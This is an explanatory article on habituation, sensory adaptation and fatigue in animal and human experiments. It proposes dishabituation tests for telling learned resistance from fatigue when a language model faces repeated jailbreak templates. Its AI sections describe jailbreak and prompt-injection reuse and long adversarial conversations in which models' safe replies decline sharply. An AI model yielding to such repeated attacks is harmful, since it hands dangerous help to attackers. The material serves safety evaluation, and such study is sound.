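# Dishabituation tests for telling learned resistance from fatigue when a language model meets the same attack repeatedly

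## What are habituation, fatigue and dishabituation, and why apply them to jailbreaks?

Habituation is a learned decline in the response to a repeated stimulus. Suppose a person moves to a desk beside a heavy fire door. They flinch at the first few slams, but by the twentieth they barely flinch at all. They have probably learned that the noise doesn't matter, but two other explanations fit just as well. The slams may have temporarily dulled their hearing, so that each one sounds fainter than the last. Or their neck and shoulder muscles may have tired, so that they still hear every slam clearly but can't flinch as hard.

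All three explanations predict the same falling count of flinches, so counting alone can't show which is right. Experimenters narrow them down with a simple test. After the twentieth slam, they introduce something different, such as a flash of light, and then slam the door again. If the flinch returns, dull ears and tired muscles become poor explanations, because a flash of light fixes neither. This return of the old response is called dishabituation.

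A similar puzzle comes up with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People trying to make a model break its safety rules often reuse tricks that have worked before, so a model in public use can be given the same trick many times. If its response changes with repetition, the change might be a sort of learning or something closer to tiredness.

### The vocabulary of habituation

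Researchers had described habituation by 1887, and different fields later called it practice effect, adaptation, extinction or fatigue, according to the review *Habituation to pain*. Richard Thompson and William Spencer drew up the first list of its behavioural characteristics in 1966. Fourteen researchers, including Thompson, met in August 2007 to revise that list. The resulting paper, *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009), defined habituation as "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation" and that involves neither sensory adaptation nor motor fatigue. Most later work uses this definition.

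Much of the work in this definition falls to the exclusions. An observer who sees a response decline has to rule out two other causes before calling it habituation:

- Sensory adaptation is a decline that occurs because the system detects the stimulus less well. Just after a camera flash, for instance, the eye barely registers a dim light that it would normally see.
- Effector fatigue is a decline that occurs because the system can no longer produce the response. After two hundred heel raises a calf muscle stops lifting the heel, however clearly the person hears the instruction to lift. In animals the usual name is motor fatigue.

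In habituation proper, according to EBSCO's *Habituation and sensitization*, the nervous system can still detect the signal and drive the muscle.

Four more terms describe what happens when the experimenter changes or stops the stimulus. Stimulus specificity means that the response to the repeated stimulus has fallen, but a different stimulus still produces it. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes an experiment in which rats worked less and less over half an hour to switch on a light at the front of their chamber, then worked harder than they had at baseline once the light moved to the rear. Dishabituation means that the response to the original stimulus rises again after a different stimulus, called the dishabituator. In *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations*, fruit flies that had stopped jumping at a smell jumped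 at it again after being shaken hard for 75 seconds.

Spontaneous recovery is the return of a response after a period without the stimulus, as when the office worker flinches at the first slam after a two-week holiday. Sensitization is a general rise in responsiveness after a strong or novel stimulus, whatever came before it. For example, a person who has just heard a car crash outside may jump at a dropped pen. Sensitization can look much like dishabituation, which is one reason the test needs careful handling.

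It is easy to confuse stimulus specificity with dishabituation, because both involve a second stimulus. They differ in which response the experimenter measures. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026), in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, turned the verbal characteristics into conditions on a series of responses, where y[k] is the size of the response at position k in the series. With A for the repeated stimulus and B for a different one, four of their conditions come to this:

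| Property | What the experimenter presents | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | A, A, A, A … | No response is larger than the one before, and the early ones shrink: y[k+1] ≤ y[k] |
| Spontaneous recovery | A … A, a rest of m periods, A | The response after the rest is larger than the last one before it: y[k+m+1] > y[k] |
| Stimulus specificity | A … A, B | The response to B is larger than the last response to A |
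| Dishabituation | A … A, B, A | The response to the final A is larger than the last response to A before B |

Smart and colleagues say a system habituates if it meets the conditions for decline and spontaneous recovery, and they treat the remaining properties as extras that only some habituating systems have. This standard is looser than the 2009 definition. A tired muscle would meet it, since it responds less with use and recovers with rest, so excluding fatigue requires more than those two rows of the table.

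The same review gives a reason to think the concept can travel beyond animals. It covers habituation in flies and cultured nerve cells, but also in *Stentor*, a single-celled organism that contracts when something jolts it, and in an electronic circuit containing a diode. The authors then build about the smallest system that can do it. Let u be the strength of the stimulus, y the response, and x an internal quantity that builds up under stimulation and drains away with time:

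dx/dt = βu − αx

y = u / (1 + xᴺ)

Here β sets how much each stimulus adds to x, α sets how fast x drains, and N (at least 1) sets how sharply the response drops as x grows. Each slam of the door raises x, which makes the next response y smaller. In a long silence, x drains towards zero and the full response comes back.

All of this requires only something that carries a trace of recent stimuli, not a brain. The equations don't specify what the trace is. The authors treat x as a memory, but the same two equations could also describe a muscle that accumulates fatigue and loses it with rest. A good fit between this model and a falling curve would therefore not show that anything had been learned.

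In the fruit fly experiment, flies apparently stopped jumping for different reasons depending on the time between presentations of the smell. The experimenters repeated the smell until each fly met the same no-jump criterion. When the gap was a minute or longer, shaking the flies restored more jumping than rest did, which is evidence against fatigue. When the gap was shorter, shaking restored about as little jumping as rest did, and the experimenters suspected that those flies were tired.

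### Language models, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model calculates how likely each possible next fragment of text is, adds one fragment, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The calculation depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has set. It also depends on the context, which is the text available to the model when it produces a response, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. In ordinary use, each turn changes the context but not the weights. A new conversation normally starts with the same weights and an empty history, although some products carry notes over from earlier conversations.

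Developers train models to decline certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon, but definitions of declining vary. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sorts replies to harmful requests into several classes. An "answered" reply attempts the request. A "refused" reply declines it and offers no other substantive help, while a "pivoted" reply leaves the request unfulfilled but helps with something else, such as safety resources. A reply that only asks for clarification has its own class. The refusal rate, the share of requests that the model explicitly declines, can therefore fall without the model giving any harmful answers, if pivots replace refusals.

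A jailbreak template is a prompt pattern meant to make a model answer a request it should refuse. The attacker can reuse it by inserting a new request each time. A variant is a reworded or slightly altered version of the template. Here, A is a template, A′ is a variant of A, and B is an unrelated template. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful answer.

Attackers reuse what works. The best evidence comes from prompt injection, which is similar to jailbreaking and uses text to make a model ignore its developer's instructions. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied Tensor Trust, an online game whose players guard a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model and try to break into other players' accounts. Players can read every attack their account has received. Within a week, they reused against other players 10.0% of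 the attacks that had broken their own defences. The figure was 0.03% for comparable texts that were circulating at the time but had never reached them. Players often modified attacks instead of copying them, so the researchers grouped texts into "variant families" by how many five-character strings they shared.

The game also produced a decline that resembles habituation. After a break-in, many victims changed their defences, and attacks from the same family then became 24.5 percentage points less successful against them, relative to other defenders. Because the players had rewritten the instructions, the success rate could fall without the models, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo, learning anything. Someone who saw only the success rate might mistake this for a model learning to resist the attack.

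Habituation requires that something from earlier encounters remains, and repeating a prompt does not always meet that requirement. In one experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the researchers sent each of 50 harmful requests to the model Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times, with no jailbreak, at a setting that lets the wording of the answers vary. This gave an unlikely answer 100 chances to appear, but no reply could depend on earlier ones because neither the weights nor the context carried any trace of them. The experiment was closer to testing 100 identical people once each than to testing one person 100 times.

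### What a changed response could mean

Template A might get a harmful answer in six of its first ten uses in a long conversation, but in only one of its last ten. Each explanation of the shrinking flinch has a counterpart for this drop.

The model may have acquired learned resistance, which is a fall in attack success caused by retained information about earlier attacks. In this case, something in the record of earlier attempts makes the model more likely to refuse A the next time, while its normal abilities remain intact.

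Alternatively, the harmful request may lose influence over the reply as other material accumulates in the context. This is called context dilution, and it resembles sensory adaptation. Repetition can weaken a model's response to text under some conditions. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, found that when a prompt repeats one word many times, each copy receives less of the model's attention (the mechanism that weighs earlier text when the model produces the next fragment). After an early peak, further copies also made the word less likely to appear one clause later. The word was still a likely continuation immediately after the block of copies, so the models had not simply failed to handle long input. Wang does not claim that models tire as people do, and a single repeated word is very different from a jailbreak.

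The model may instead have broken down more generally, which resembles effector fatigue. Late in a very long conversation, it may produce muddled text whatever the request. The attack then fails, but a harmless request, such as one for a bread recipe, would fail too.

A safety team would interpret the same drop, from six in ten to one in ten, differently depending on its cause. Learned resistance is worth keeping. Dilution protects the model only while the surrounding clutter stays in place, and a breakdown is a fault that stops attacks along with everything else.

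The analogy can also mislead. A falling refusal rate on harmful requests normally means that a model has become less safe, whereas it is healthy to stop flinching at a harmless door. Whether a decline indicates resistance or failure therefore depends on whether the experimenter counts refusals or successful attacks.

The decline that researchers have measured in long conversations is mostly a decline in safe replies. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had an automated user pursue one harmful aim through conversations of up to 101 turns. Across three models and two harmful prompts, the share of safe replies started at 85 to 100% and ended at 15 to 44%. This is strong evidence that something changes, at least in those models. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that their method makes it hard to separate the effects of repetition,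 conversation length, accumulated user messages and the model's own earlier replies, because all of these increase together as the conversation continues.

A dishabituation test is meant to distinguish learned resistance from fatigue by changing one thing partway through a series of repeated attacks. As of December 2026, no known published study runs the full test on jailbreaks, with a repeated template, a different stimulus, a return to the original template and the necessary controls. The closest match in name is *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), which combines "habituation" with interruption in base models, which haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants. In that study, habituation is a rule that penalises the model for repeating its own recent words, and the interruption is a periodic change of subject. The study evaluated how surprising and well connected judges found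 the resulting text, not whether the model refused requests.

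## How do experiments tell habituation from sensory adaptation and fatigue?

An experimenter has three main ways to find out why a person has stopped flinching at a slamming fire door:

1. Substitute a different stimulus. In place of the next slam, the experimenter drops a metal tray and watches whether the person flinches at the tray. This tests stimulus specificity.
2. Insert a different stimulus, then return to the original, as with the flash of light before another slam. This tests for dishabituation.
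3. Compare recovery after fast and slow repetition. One person hears the door every ten seconds and another hears it every ten minutes. After the same number of slams the door stays quiet, and the experimenter measures how long each person takes to regain a full flinch.

The rival explanations predict different results. In the table below, A is the repeated stimulus and B is the different one.

| Explanation | Response to B | Response to A after B, compared with A after an equally long rest | Recovery after fast repetition, compared with slow |
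|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Stronger than the last response to A | Stronger | Usually sooner |
| Sensory adaptation | Weak if B reaches the same receptors, strong if it reaches fresh ones | No stronger | No sooner, and probably later |
| Effector fatigue | Weak, if B calls for the same movement | No stronger, and perhaps weaker | No sooner, and probably later |

Some of these predictions depend on a good choice of B. If the slams have dulled the person's hearing only for low-pitched sounds, they will still hear the high clatter of a tray, and the flinch will return even though the cause was sensory adaptation. The experimenter also has to measure the same movement throughout, because someone whose neck is too exhausted to flinch can still blink at a falling tray.

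### Substituting a different stimulus

In the early 1900s, the British physiologist Charles Sherrington used substitution to find out which part of a fading reflex had tired. He worked with dogs whose spinal cords he had cut off from their brains. Stimulating the skin of the shoulder still made the dogs scratch with a hind leg. If he kept stimulating one spot, the scratching slowed, became irregular and stopped. He loosely called this fatigue.

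He then stimulated the skin two or more centimetres away, and the scratching came back easily. At closer spots it came back more weakly. The same leg did the scratching in every case, so its muscles could not have been exhausted. He drew the same conclusion from a second reflex. When a dog's leg no longer bent after its foot was stimulated, the muscles that bend it still contracted normally during scratching.

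This left the nerve endings in the skin and the connections inside the spinal cord as possible sites of the change. Moving the stimulus to a new spot could not decide between them, because a new spot has fresh nerve endings. Sherrington allowed that tired endings might contribute, but he placed most of the change inside the cord, probably at the first junction between nerve cells. His reason was that the weakness spread to neighbouring spots in much the same way as stimuli at neighbouring spots reinforced one another, and he thought this reinforcement happened in the cord.

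Sherrington also considered whether the stimulus itself had weakened, a possibility missing from the table. An electric current can alter the skin under the electrode so that less current gets through. He repeated the experiment with mechanical stimulation and saw much the same decline. Any experiment on repetition needs a similar check, since a steadily weakening stimulus would make responses decline even in an animal that had not changed.

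In a more recent study, *Dynamics of the perception and EEG signals* (2020), people's sensations and brain responses faded as a device repeatedly warmed or cooled their skin. The responses faded less when the device moved to a different patch of skin between cycles, which the researchers took as a sign that receptors in the skin were partly responsible. So a response that fades less when the site changes can count as evidence for sensory adaptation. A result like Sherrington's is good evidence against muscle fatigue, but on its own it does little to rule out sensory adaptation.

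The same caution applies when B belongs to a different sense. *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)* (2021) describes beetle pupae that contract their abdomens in response to light or vibration, and do so less with repetition. It argues against sensory adaptation partly because contractions increased in a group that received both light and vibration. An increase after switching from light to vibration shows that the abdomen can still contract. It is weaker evidence that the light receptors still work, because an animal blinded by the light could still feel a vibration. To test the receptors, B should ideally stimulate the same ones as A but differ in some other way.

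The rat experiment in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* came closer to this ideal. The rats could switch on a light by poking their snouts into a hole, although a poke worked only about once a minute on average. When the experimenters moved the light from the front of the chamber to the rear after half an hour, the rats poked more than they had at the same stage of ordinary sessions. This comparison accounts for anything that normally happens to a rat between the thirtieth and the sixtieth minute.

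Poking takes the same effort wherever the light is, so muscle fatigue can't explain the rise. An animal working for food or water may stop because it has had enough, but these rats were working for light, so fullness can't explain the rise either. The researchers also rule out sensory adaptation, which is reasonable because the rats saw both lights with the same eyes. The front light may have fallen on a different part of the retina from the rear one, but rats move around, so this seems unlikely to account for the whole effect.

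### One inequality, two different trials

Smart and colleagues give the specificity and dishabituation tests the same inequality. Here y[k] is again the response to presentation k, measured at its peak, and the response to A has already fallen by then. Their full criteria, slightly reworded, are:

- Specificity: there is a stimulus s such that, when s takes the place of A at presentation k+1, y[k+1] > y[k].
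- Dishabituation: there is a stimulus v such that, when v occurs between presentations k and k+1 and A still occupies presentation k+1, y[k+1] > y[k].

So y[k+1] is the response to the new stimulus in the first criterion and to the old one in the second, where the response to v itself doesn't count. A person might jump at the flash of light, but the experimenter ignores the jump and measures the response to the next slam.

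An experimenter can run both tests in one series by presenting A until the response falls, then B once, then A again. The response to B, at presentation k+1, tests specificity, and the response to the final A, at presentation k+2, tests dishabituation. The experimenter compares each with y[k], the last response to A before B.

The person may flinch at the tray but not at the next slam. Their neck evidently works, but they may have learned to ignore the door, or the slams may have dulled their hearing for that particular sound. If they flinch at the next slam too, dulled hearing becomes much harder to defend as an explanation, because the clatter of a tray would not restore their hearing. Returning to A is useful mainly because the final slam requires the same receptors and muscles that the earlier slams might have worn out.

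Experiments do not always keep the tests separate. In what the rat researchers called a dishabituation test, they played a loud warbling tone from minute 30 to minute 36 of an hour-long session and left the light where it was. Poking rose above its usual level, but they measured the rise while the tone was still playing. Strictly, the criterion calls for the response to A after the other stimulus. The rise is still good evidence that the rats were not exhausted, but it is weaker evidence that the light had regained any of its appeal, because a loud noise may simply make a rat more active. Counting pokes at a hole that never switched on a light would help distinguish these two explanations.

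The same review describes an experiment in which people clicked a square on a computer screen to earn food, pictures or remarks such as "good job". Once a person's rate of clicking had dropped below a third of its starting level, the experimenters changed the type, amount or schedule of the reward, or the colour of the screen. Control participants had no change. Among those who did, 89% clicked faster afterwards, which the reviewers describe as consistent with "stimulus specificity and/or dishabituation". The figure doesn't separate the two effects, because it pools new types of reward, which replace the original one, with changes such as screen colour, which leave it in place. The recovery does make fatigue in the hand an unlikely explanation for most of the slowdown.

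### Flies, shaking and the need for a rested group

The formal criterion for dishabituation compares the response after B with the response before it. This comparison is fair in Smart and colleagues' equations, because A continues at its usual intervals and, without B, the next response could not be larger than the last. In animal experiments, presenting B usually takes time, during which the animal rests, and the animal's behaviour also varies by chance from one trial to the next. Either the rest or the chance variation can increase the next response even if B has no effect.

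The fruit fly experiment in *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations* dealt with both problems by adding a second group. The flies were all male, and each sat alone in a transparent tube with air flowing through it. At set intervals, a valve sent in air carrying benzaldehyde, which smells of almonds, for four seconds. The researchers recorded whether the fly jumped during those four seconds or the next three. They considered a fly habituated once it had failed to jump four times in a row.

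The researchers then put some of the habituated flies, still in their tubes, on a laboratory shaker for 75 seconds, returned them to the apparatus and presented the smell again two minutes after the last training trial. They left other habituated flies undisturbed for the same two minutes before presenting the smell. The share of shaken flies that jumped was the dishabituation score, and the share of undisturbed flies that jumped was the spontaneous recovery score.

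Suppose that 40% of the shaken flies jumped. Every one of them had just ignored the smell four times running, so this looks like a large effect. If 35% of the undisturbed flies also jumped, however, almost all of the increase came from resting. What matters is the gap between the groups, so a more useful criterion for real animals is:

response to A after B > response to A after an equal rest without B

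The undisturbed group controls for chance as well as for rest. The experimenters selected each fly after a run of failures to jump, and such a run is partly luck. A fly that always has a 50% chance of jumping will fail four times in a row after 30 trials on average, and will still have a 50% chance of jumping on the next trial. An experimenter who tested only shaken flies might attribute that jump to the shaking. Because the experimenters selected the flies in both groups the same way, the selection alone could not produce a difference between them.

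The researchers ran this comparison after training flies at seven different intervals between training trials. The wait before the final test was always two minutes.

| Gap between training trials | Shaken flies compared with undisturbed flies | What the researchers concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or 30 seconds | Similar share jumped | Fatigue was probably present |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 minutes | Significantly more shaken flies jumped | Habituation, with fatigue an unlikely explanation |

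The results at the longer gaps are persuasive because shaking a fly for more than a minute should, if anything, tire its muscles. The muscles were evidently able to produce a jump all along.

The results at the shorter gaps are harder to interpret. Fatigue may explain them, since these flies had little time to recover between jumps. But the shaken and undisturbed groups would also look alike if the rapid series had produced an unusually deep habituation that 75 seconds of shaking could not reverse. The fixed two-minute wait before the test also affected the schedules differently. It was eight times the usual gap for flies that had met the smell every 15 seconds, but 18 minutes shorter than the usual gap for flies on the 20-minute schedule. A long rest can shrink the difference between the groups by letting the undisturbed flies recover as well, but this can't fully explain the results, because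 fewer of the shaken flies jumped after short gaps than after long ones. The groups were also fairly small, with four to eight flies per condition on each of four days. The researchers avoided the problem by using gaps of a minute or more from then on.

A gap between trials that is long enough to prevent fatigue in one animal may be too short for another. The researchers also tested flies with mutations in *dunce* and *rutabaga*, two genes that affect memory. When the smell came once a minute, shaking restored less jumping in two of the three mutant strains than in normal flies. The researchers suspected that these mutants tired more easily, so they widened the gap to five minutes. Shaking then restored more jumping in all the mutants, and only the *rutabaga* flies still recovered less than normal flies. This is consistent with fatigue having affected the one-minute results. Fatigue may also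 bear on the study's main finding, that most of the mutants took more trials than normal flies to stop jumping. If fatigue helped them stop, their deficit in habituation may have been larger than it looked.

The fly researchers also checked for sensory adaptation. They reasoned that a stronger smell should dull the sense of smell faster, so adaptation would make flies stop jumping sooner at high concentrations. Habituation, in contrast, usually takes longer with strong stimuli. The flies took more trials to stop as the concentration rose, up to about 2.5%. Similarly, Sherrington had noticed that his dogs' reflexes faded sooner under a weak stimulus than under a strong one.

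This check is less reliable than the comparison with undisturbed flies. Fresh flies were already less likely to jump at a faint smell, and a fly that jumps less often will reach four failures in a row sooner even if it learns nothing. The imaginary fly that jumps on half of all trials takes 30 trials on average to get there, while one that jumps on four trials in five takes 780. Part of the pattern across concentrations could therefore reflect differences in how often the flies jumped at the start. A fairer version would measure each fly's decline as a fraction of its initial response.

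### Fast and slow repetition

The third control measures how a response recovers after the stimulus stops. If fatigue or sensory adaptation caused the decline, harder use should require a longer rest. Suppose a muscle works normally when its fatigue is at or below 1 unit, and rest halves its fatigue every minute. It would need three minutes to recover from a fast series of contractions that left it with 8 units, but only one minute after a slow series of the same number of contractions that left it with 2 units.

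Habituation often shows the opposite pattern. The list of characteristics that Rankin and colleagues revised includes the observation that more frequent stimulation produces a faster or deeper decline and also a faster spontaneous recovery. Smart and colleagues express the part about recovery as follows. Let T₁ and T₂ be two gaps between presentations, with T₁ shorter than T₂. After k presentations the stimulus stops, and m₁ and m₂ count how many gaps pass before the response is back within a small margin of its original size. The condition is:

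m₁T₁ ≤ m₂T₂

In words, the animal on the faster schedule must take no longer to recover, measured in minutes and not in missed presentations.

Faster repetition produces a deeper decline in the response but a quicker recovery. Smart and colleagues show that two traces like the x in their simple model are enough to produce this pattern, if the first passes its weakened signal on to the second. The first trace drains quickly and the second slowly. When stimuli arrive in rapid succession, the quick trace fills up and lets little through, so the slow trace hardly builds up. Once the stimuli stop, the quick trace drains and the response soon recovers. When stimuli arrive slowly, the quick trace empties between them and lets each one through at nearly full strength. The slow trace then fills up, and the response recovers only as that trace drains.

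Faster recovery after frequent stimulation is hard to explain by simple fatigue, but the control is not decisive. A system with only one trace doesn't show this faster recovery, yet it meets Smart and colleagues' minimum conditions for habituation, so failing the test doesn't establish fatigue. Passing it doesn't establish learning either, because the two traces, like the single one, need not be memories. The comparison is most useful when a dishabituation test supports the same conclusion.

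Experimenters also have to measure recovery, because the speed of the decline can have more than one explanation. The flies stopped jumping after fewer trials when the smell came more often. The researchers noted that flies on slow schedules may have forgotten more between trials or may have been less tired. Separating these explanations would have required full recovery curves after both fast and slow training. The researchers traced recovery over an hour only for flies trained once a minute, which took about 60 minutes to regain their original level of jumping.

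### Both tests in one sequence

Baracchi, Devaud and colleagues (2017), in *Pheromones modulate reward responsiveness and non-associative learning in honey bees*, ran the substitution and the return to A in a single series. A bee extends its proboscis, or feeding tongue, when sugar water touches its antennae. The experimenters touched each bee's antennae with a 10% sugar solution 30 times, ten seconds apart, and the bees responded less and less. Ten seconds after the last touch, the experimenters used a 50% solution once, then returned to 10% after another ten seconds.

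More bees extended the proboscis to the 50% solution than had at the end of the series, which shows stimulus specificity. More also responded to the final 10% touch, which shows dishabituation. The researchers had exposed each of the four groups beforehand to one of three pheromone components or to plain mineral oil, and both increases appeared in every group. They concluded that the decline was habituation, not fatigue or sensory adaptation.

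The bees' response to the strong 50% solution is good evidence against fatigue, because it shows they could still extend the proboscis. It is weaker evidence against sensory adaptation, because the solution was a stronger version of the same stimulus, and a stronger stimulus can still activate dulled receptors. Sherrington found that a scratch reflex that had stopped returned at once when he increased the current at the same electrode.

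The final 10% touch is much better evidence on this point. If sugar had dulled the bees' receptors, a dose five times as concentrated should have dulled them further, and the bees should then have responded less to the weak solution. Instead they responded more, so the return to A rules out dulled receptors, an explanation that the substitution alone would have left open.

Baracchi and colleagues report no group that went without the 50% touch. The final touch came 20 seconds after the previous 10% touch, instead of the usual ten, so a little of the increase may have come from the extra rest. The extra rest was short and the increase was clear in every group, but a group that rested without the 50% touch would easily have settled the question, as the fly experiment shows.

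The stronger solution could also have raised the bees' responsiveness in general. Concentrated sugar is a sign of rich food, and a bee that has just met it might extend its proboscis more readily to almost anything. This would be sensitization, and the experiment cannot distinguish it from a reversal of habituation. Researchers could check for it by touching some bees with plain water before and after the 50% solution. If the bees became more likely to respond to water as well, their general responsiveness had risen. Either explanation would still count against fatigue and dulled receptors, because a worn-out bee could not respond more however excited it was. Researchers still disagree about whether dishabituation is itself a form of sensitization, according to Schmid, Wilson and Rankin (2015), in *Habituation mechanisms and their importance for cognitive function*.

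A gentler stimulus for B would reduce the risk of sensitization, but it might not restore the response. Stahlman (2011) describes crabs that had stopped withdrawing from the sight of a predator. A 10-second noise at 89 decibels produced no significant dishabituation. In a second experiment, the noise lasted 50 seconds at 95 decibels, about twice the sound pressure, and the crabs began to withdraw again. With only the first result, the crabs' failure to respond might have been mistaken for fatigue. The formal criterion requires only that some stimulus restores the response, so a failure with one stimulus doesn't rule out habituation. The longer, louder noise was also more likely to have put the crabs on general alert, and Stahlman suggests that sensitization was part of the reason they responded.

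## What does dishabituation prove, and when does it mislead?

If a flash of light brings back a person's flinch at a slamming door, their ears and neck were probably working all along. This holds whether the flash disrupted what they had learned about the door or left that learning in place and put them on edge. In the second case, the habituation should show again as soon as they calm down.

### Three accounts of the returning response

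In the early 1960s, the Soviet psychologist Evgeny Sokolov proposed that the nervous system builds a model of a repeated stimulus and compares each new input with it. A mismatch triggers the orienting reflex, which turns attention towards something new, and a close match suppresses the reflex. After twenty slams, the match is close. On this account, the flash disrupts habituation itself, so the next slam is partly new again.

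Philip Groves and Richard Thompson gave a different explanation in 1970. Recordings from cat spinal cords had shown two main types of nerve cell. Some responded less with each repetition, while others responded more at first. Groves and Thompson inferred that the observed response combines two processes, one that weakens the particular pathway from stimulus to response and one that sets the general level of arousal.

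Suppose a fresh flinch measures 10 units and habituation subtracts 8, leaving 2. A flash that adds 4 units through arousal raises the flinch to 6, although habituation still subtracts 8. Once the arousal wears off, the flinch should drop back to 2. Lecture slides from Florida State University illustrate this prediction with a delayed test in which the habituated response may reappear. If the flash had instead damaged a stored model, the flinch should presumably stay up until further slams repaired the model. This delayed test would also need a rested comparison group.

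Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, treats habituation as a problem of statistical inference. An animal receives noisy signals and has to estimate whether its situation is dangerous. Its response equals the probability that the true state exceeds a danger threshold:

y = Φ((m − ψ)/σ)

Here m is the animal's current estimate, σ is its uncertainty, ψ is the threshold, and Φ converts the result into a probability under a normal distribution. Harmless repetition mainly reduces the uncertainty. With ψ = 1, m = 0.5 and σ = 1, the probability of a flinch is 31%. If twenty slams reduce σ to 0.25, the probability falls to 2%. A strong, unfamiliar stimulus then raises the estimate for the door too, because the model links the two estimates. If m rises to 0.75, the probability of a flinch increases to 16%.

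The accounts differ in what else should happen after the flash:

| Account | What the flash does | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Sokolov | Disrupts the habituation process | The flinch returns even in people whose arousal has barely changed |
| Groves and Thompson | Raises arousal and leaves habituation intact | The flinch rises in step with arousal and fades with it, and other responses rise too |
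| Gershman | Shifts the estimate of how dangerous the door is | Stronger flashes restore more of the flinch, and the return is larger where the habituation was more specific to the door |

All three predict a larger flinch at the next slam, so an ordinary dishabituation test can't distinguish between them. An experimenter needs to distinguish between them to find out whether the learning is still there, but not to rule out fatigue.

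### Does arousal explain the return?

If dishabituation is only added arousal, the people whose arousal rises most should also show the most dishabituation. Steiner and Barry (2014), in *The mechanism of dishabituation*, tested this by playing tones to 24 students while electrodes on two fingers measured their skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. They used the brief jump in conductance that a tone produces as the response, and the slowly changing level underneath as the measure of arousal.

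Each student heard ten identical tones, then one of a different pitch, then two to four more of the original. They did this twice, once with no task and once while silently counting the tones. In an earlier study, Steiner and Barry had left only five to seven seconds between tones, and when the tones mattered to the listener, the response to the different tone continued into the next trial. This time they left 13 to 15 seconds, long enough for the response to finish.

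The responses shrank over the first ten tones. The odd tone produced a larger response than the tenth tone had, and so did the original tone when it came back. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.24 for the first increase and 0.27 for the second, both large by convention. Arousal also rose after the odd tone, but the change in a student's arousal barely predicted the amount of dishabituation. The correlations were 0.21 with no task and 0.17 during counting, and neither was significantly above zero. Steiner and Barry concluded that dishabituation disrupts habituation, as Sokolov had proposed.

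The experiment is much better evidence that dishabituation happened than that arousal played no part in it. With 24 people, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.21 to 0.57 for the correlation of 0.21, and about −0.25 to 0.54 for the correlation of 0.17. Both intervals include zero as well as fairly strong correlations. With this sample size, a correlation had to be above about 0.34 to pass Steiner and Barry's one-sided test. If the true correlation were 0.3, roughly six in ten such experiments would miss it.

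Noise makes the problem worse. Each student's dishabituation and arousal scores were each the difference between two single trials, and random variation in either score pulls the correlation towards zero. If half the variation in each score were noise, a true correlation of 0.42 would show up as 0.21.

The same data suggest that arousal also played some role. Within each trial, students with a higher skin conductance level tended to produce larger responses, with an average correlation of just over 0.4. Steiner and Barry take this to mean that arousal amplifies every response, including the dishabituated one. If they are right, and the odd tone raised arousal, then arousal should account for some of the increase. The study is therefore fairly weak evidence against the claim that dishabituation is only sensitization, and it fits well with a mixture of the two processes.

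Rest may have contributed too. The twelfth tone came 26 to 30 seconds after the tenth, twice the usual gap between original tones, and no group waited that long without hearing the odd tone.

### Specificity without dishabituation

Muenssinger, Stingl and colleagues (2013), in *Auditory habituation to simple tones*, ran both standard tests on 14 adults and 29 children aged 9 to 11, with awkward results. The participants watched a silent film while hearing 100 short trains of tones, each with five tones at 500 Hz, one at 750 Hz and two more at 500 Hz. The researchers measured the magnetic field that the brain produces about a tenth of a second after each tone. They discarded the recordings of seven children who moved too much.

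In the adults, the response fell over the first five tones and jumped at the sixth, a different tone, which shows stimulus specificity. When the original tone returned as the seventh, the response was not significantly larger than the response to the fifth (p = 0.232). Someone using only the dishabituation test might have attributed the decline to sensory adaptation, but would have called it habituation using only the specificity test.

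Muenssinger and colleagues favored habituation over fatigue as the explanation. They had deliberately picked two similar tones so that both would activate mostly the same nerve cells. If those cells had tired, the sixth tone, at 750 Hz, should also have produced a weak response. They suspect that the tones' similarity also made the 750 Hz tone too mild to restore the response to the original. A stimulus similar enough to test for fatigue in this way may therefore be too mild to test for dishabituation.

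Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much the two groups of cells overlap, which the experiment did not measure. Cells tuned closely to 500 Hz could have tired while cells tuned nearer 750 Hz did not. The response would then be weak at the fifth tone, strong at the sixth and weak again at the seventh, as it was in the adults. The tones were also only 300 milliseconds apart, which left tired cells little time to recover. However, the average response to the seventh tone was slightly larger than to the fifth, and with only 14 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest dishabituation effect.

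The children showed no significant decline, specificity or dishabituation within the trains, but their responses did fall between the first 30 trains and the next 30. The researchers speculate that the children paid more attention to the sounds and heard each train as a single repeated stimulus. If so, the experimenters were looking for habituation to the wrong stimulus. A test can fail this way when the experimenter and the subject divide the same series into different units.

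### Any variable that can be reset can pass

The adults passed the specificity test and failed the dishabituation test. It is easy to build a system that does the reverse. In the minimal model from Smart and colleagues, a quantity x builds up with stimulation, drains away with time and weakens the response y. They add a dishabituator by subtracting one term:

dx/dt = βu − αx − κvx

y = u / (1 + xᴺ)

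Here v is the strength of the different stimulus, and κ sets how effectively it removes x. When that stimulus is present, x drains at the rate α + κv instead of α.

A simplified version shows the effect. Let N = 1, and treat each presentation of the stimulus A as a brief pulse of strength 1. Each pulse adds 2 to x just after the response, and x then halves before the next time slot. After five presentations, the sixth slot either stays empty or contains a dishabituator strong enough to remove four-fifths of x.

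| Slot | Event | x just before the response | Response y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | A | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | A | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | A | 1.75 | 0.36 |
| 5 | A | 1.88 | 0.35 |
| 7, after an empty slot | A | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 7, after the dishabituator | A | 0.19 | 0.84 |

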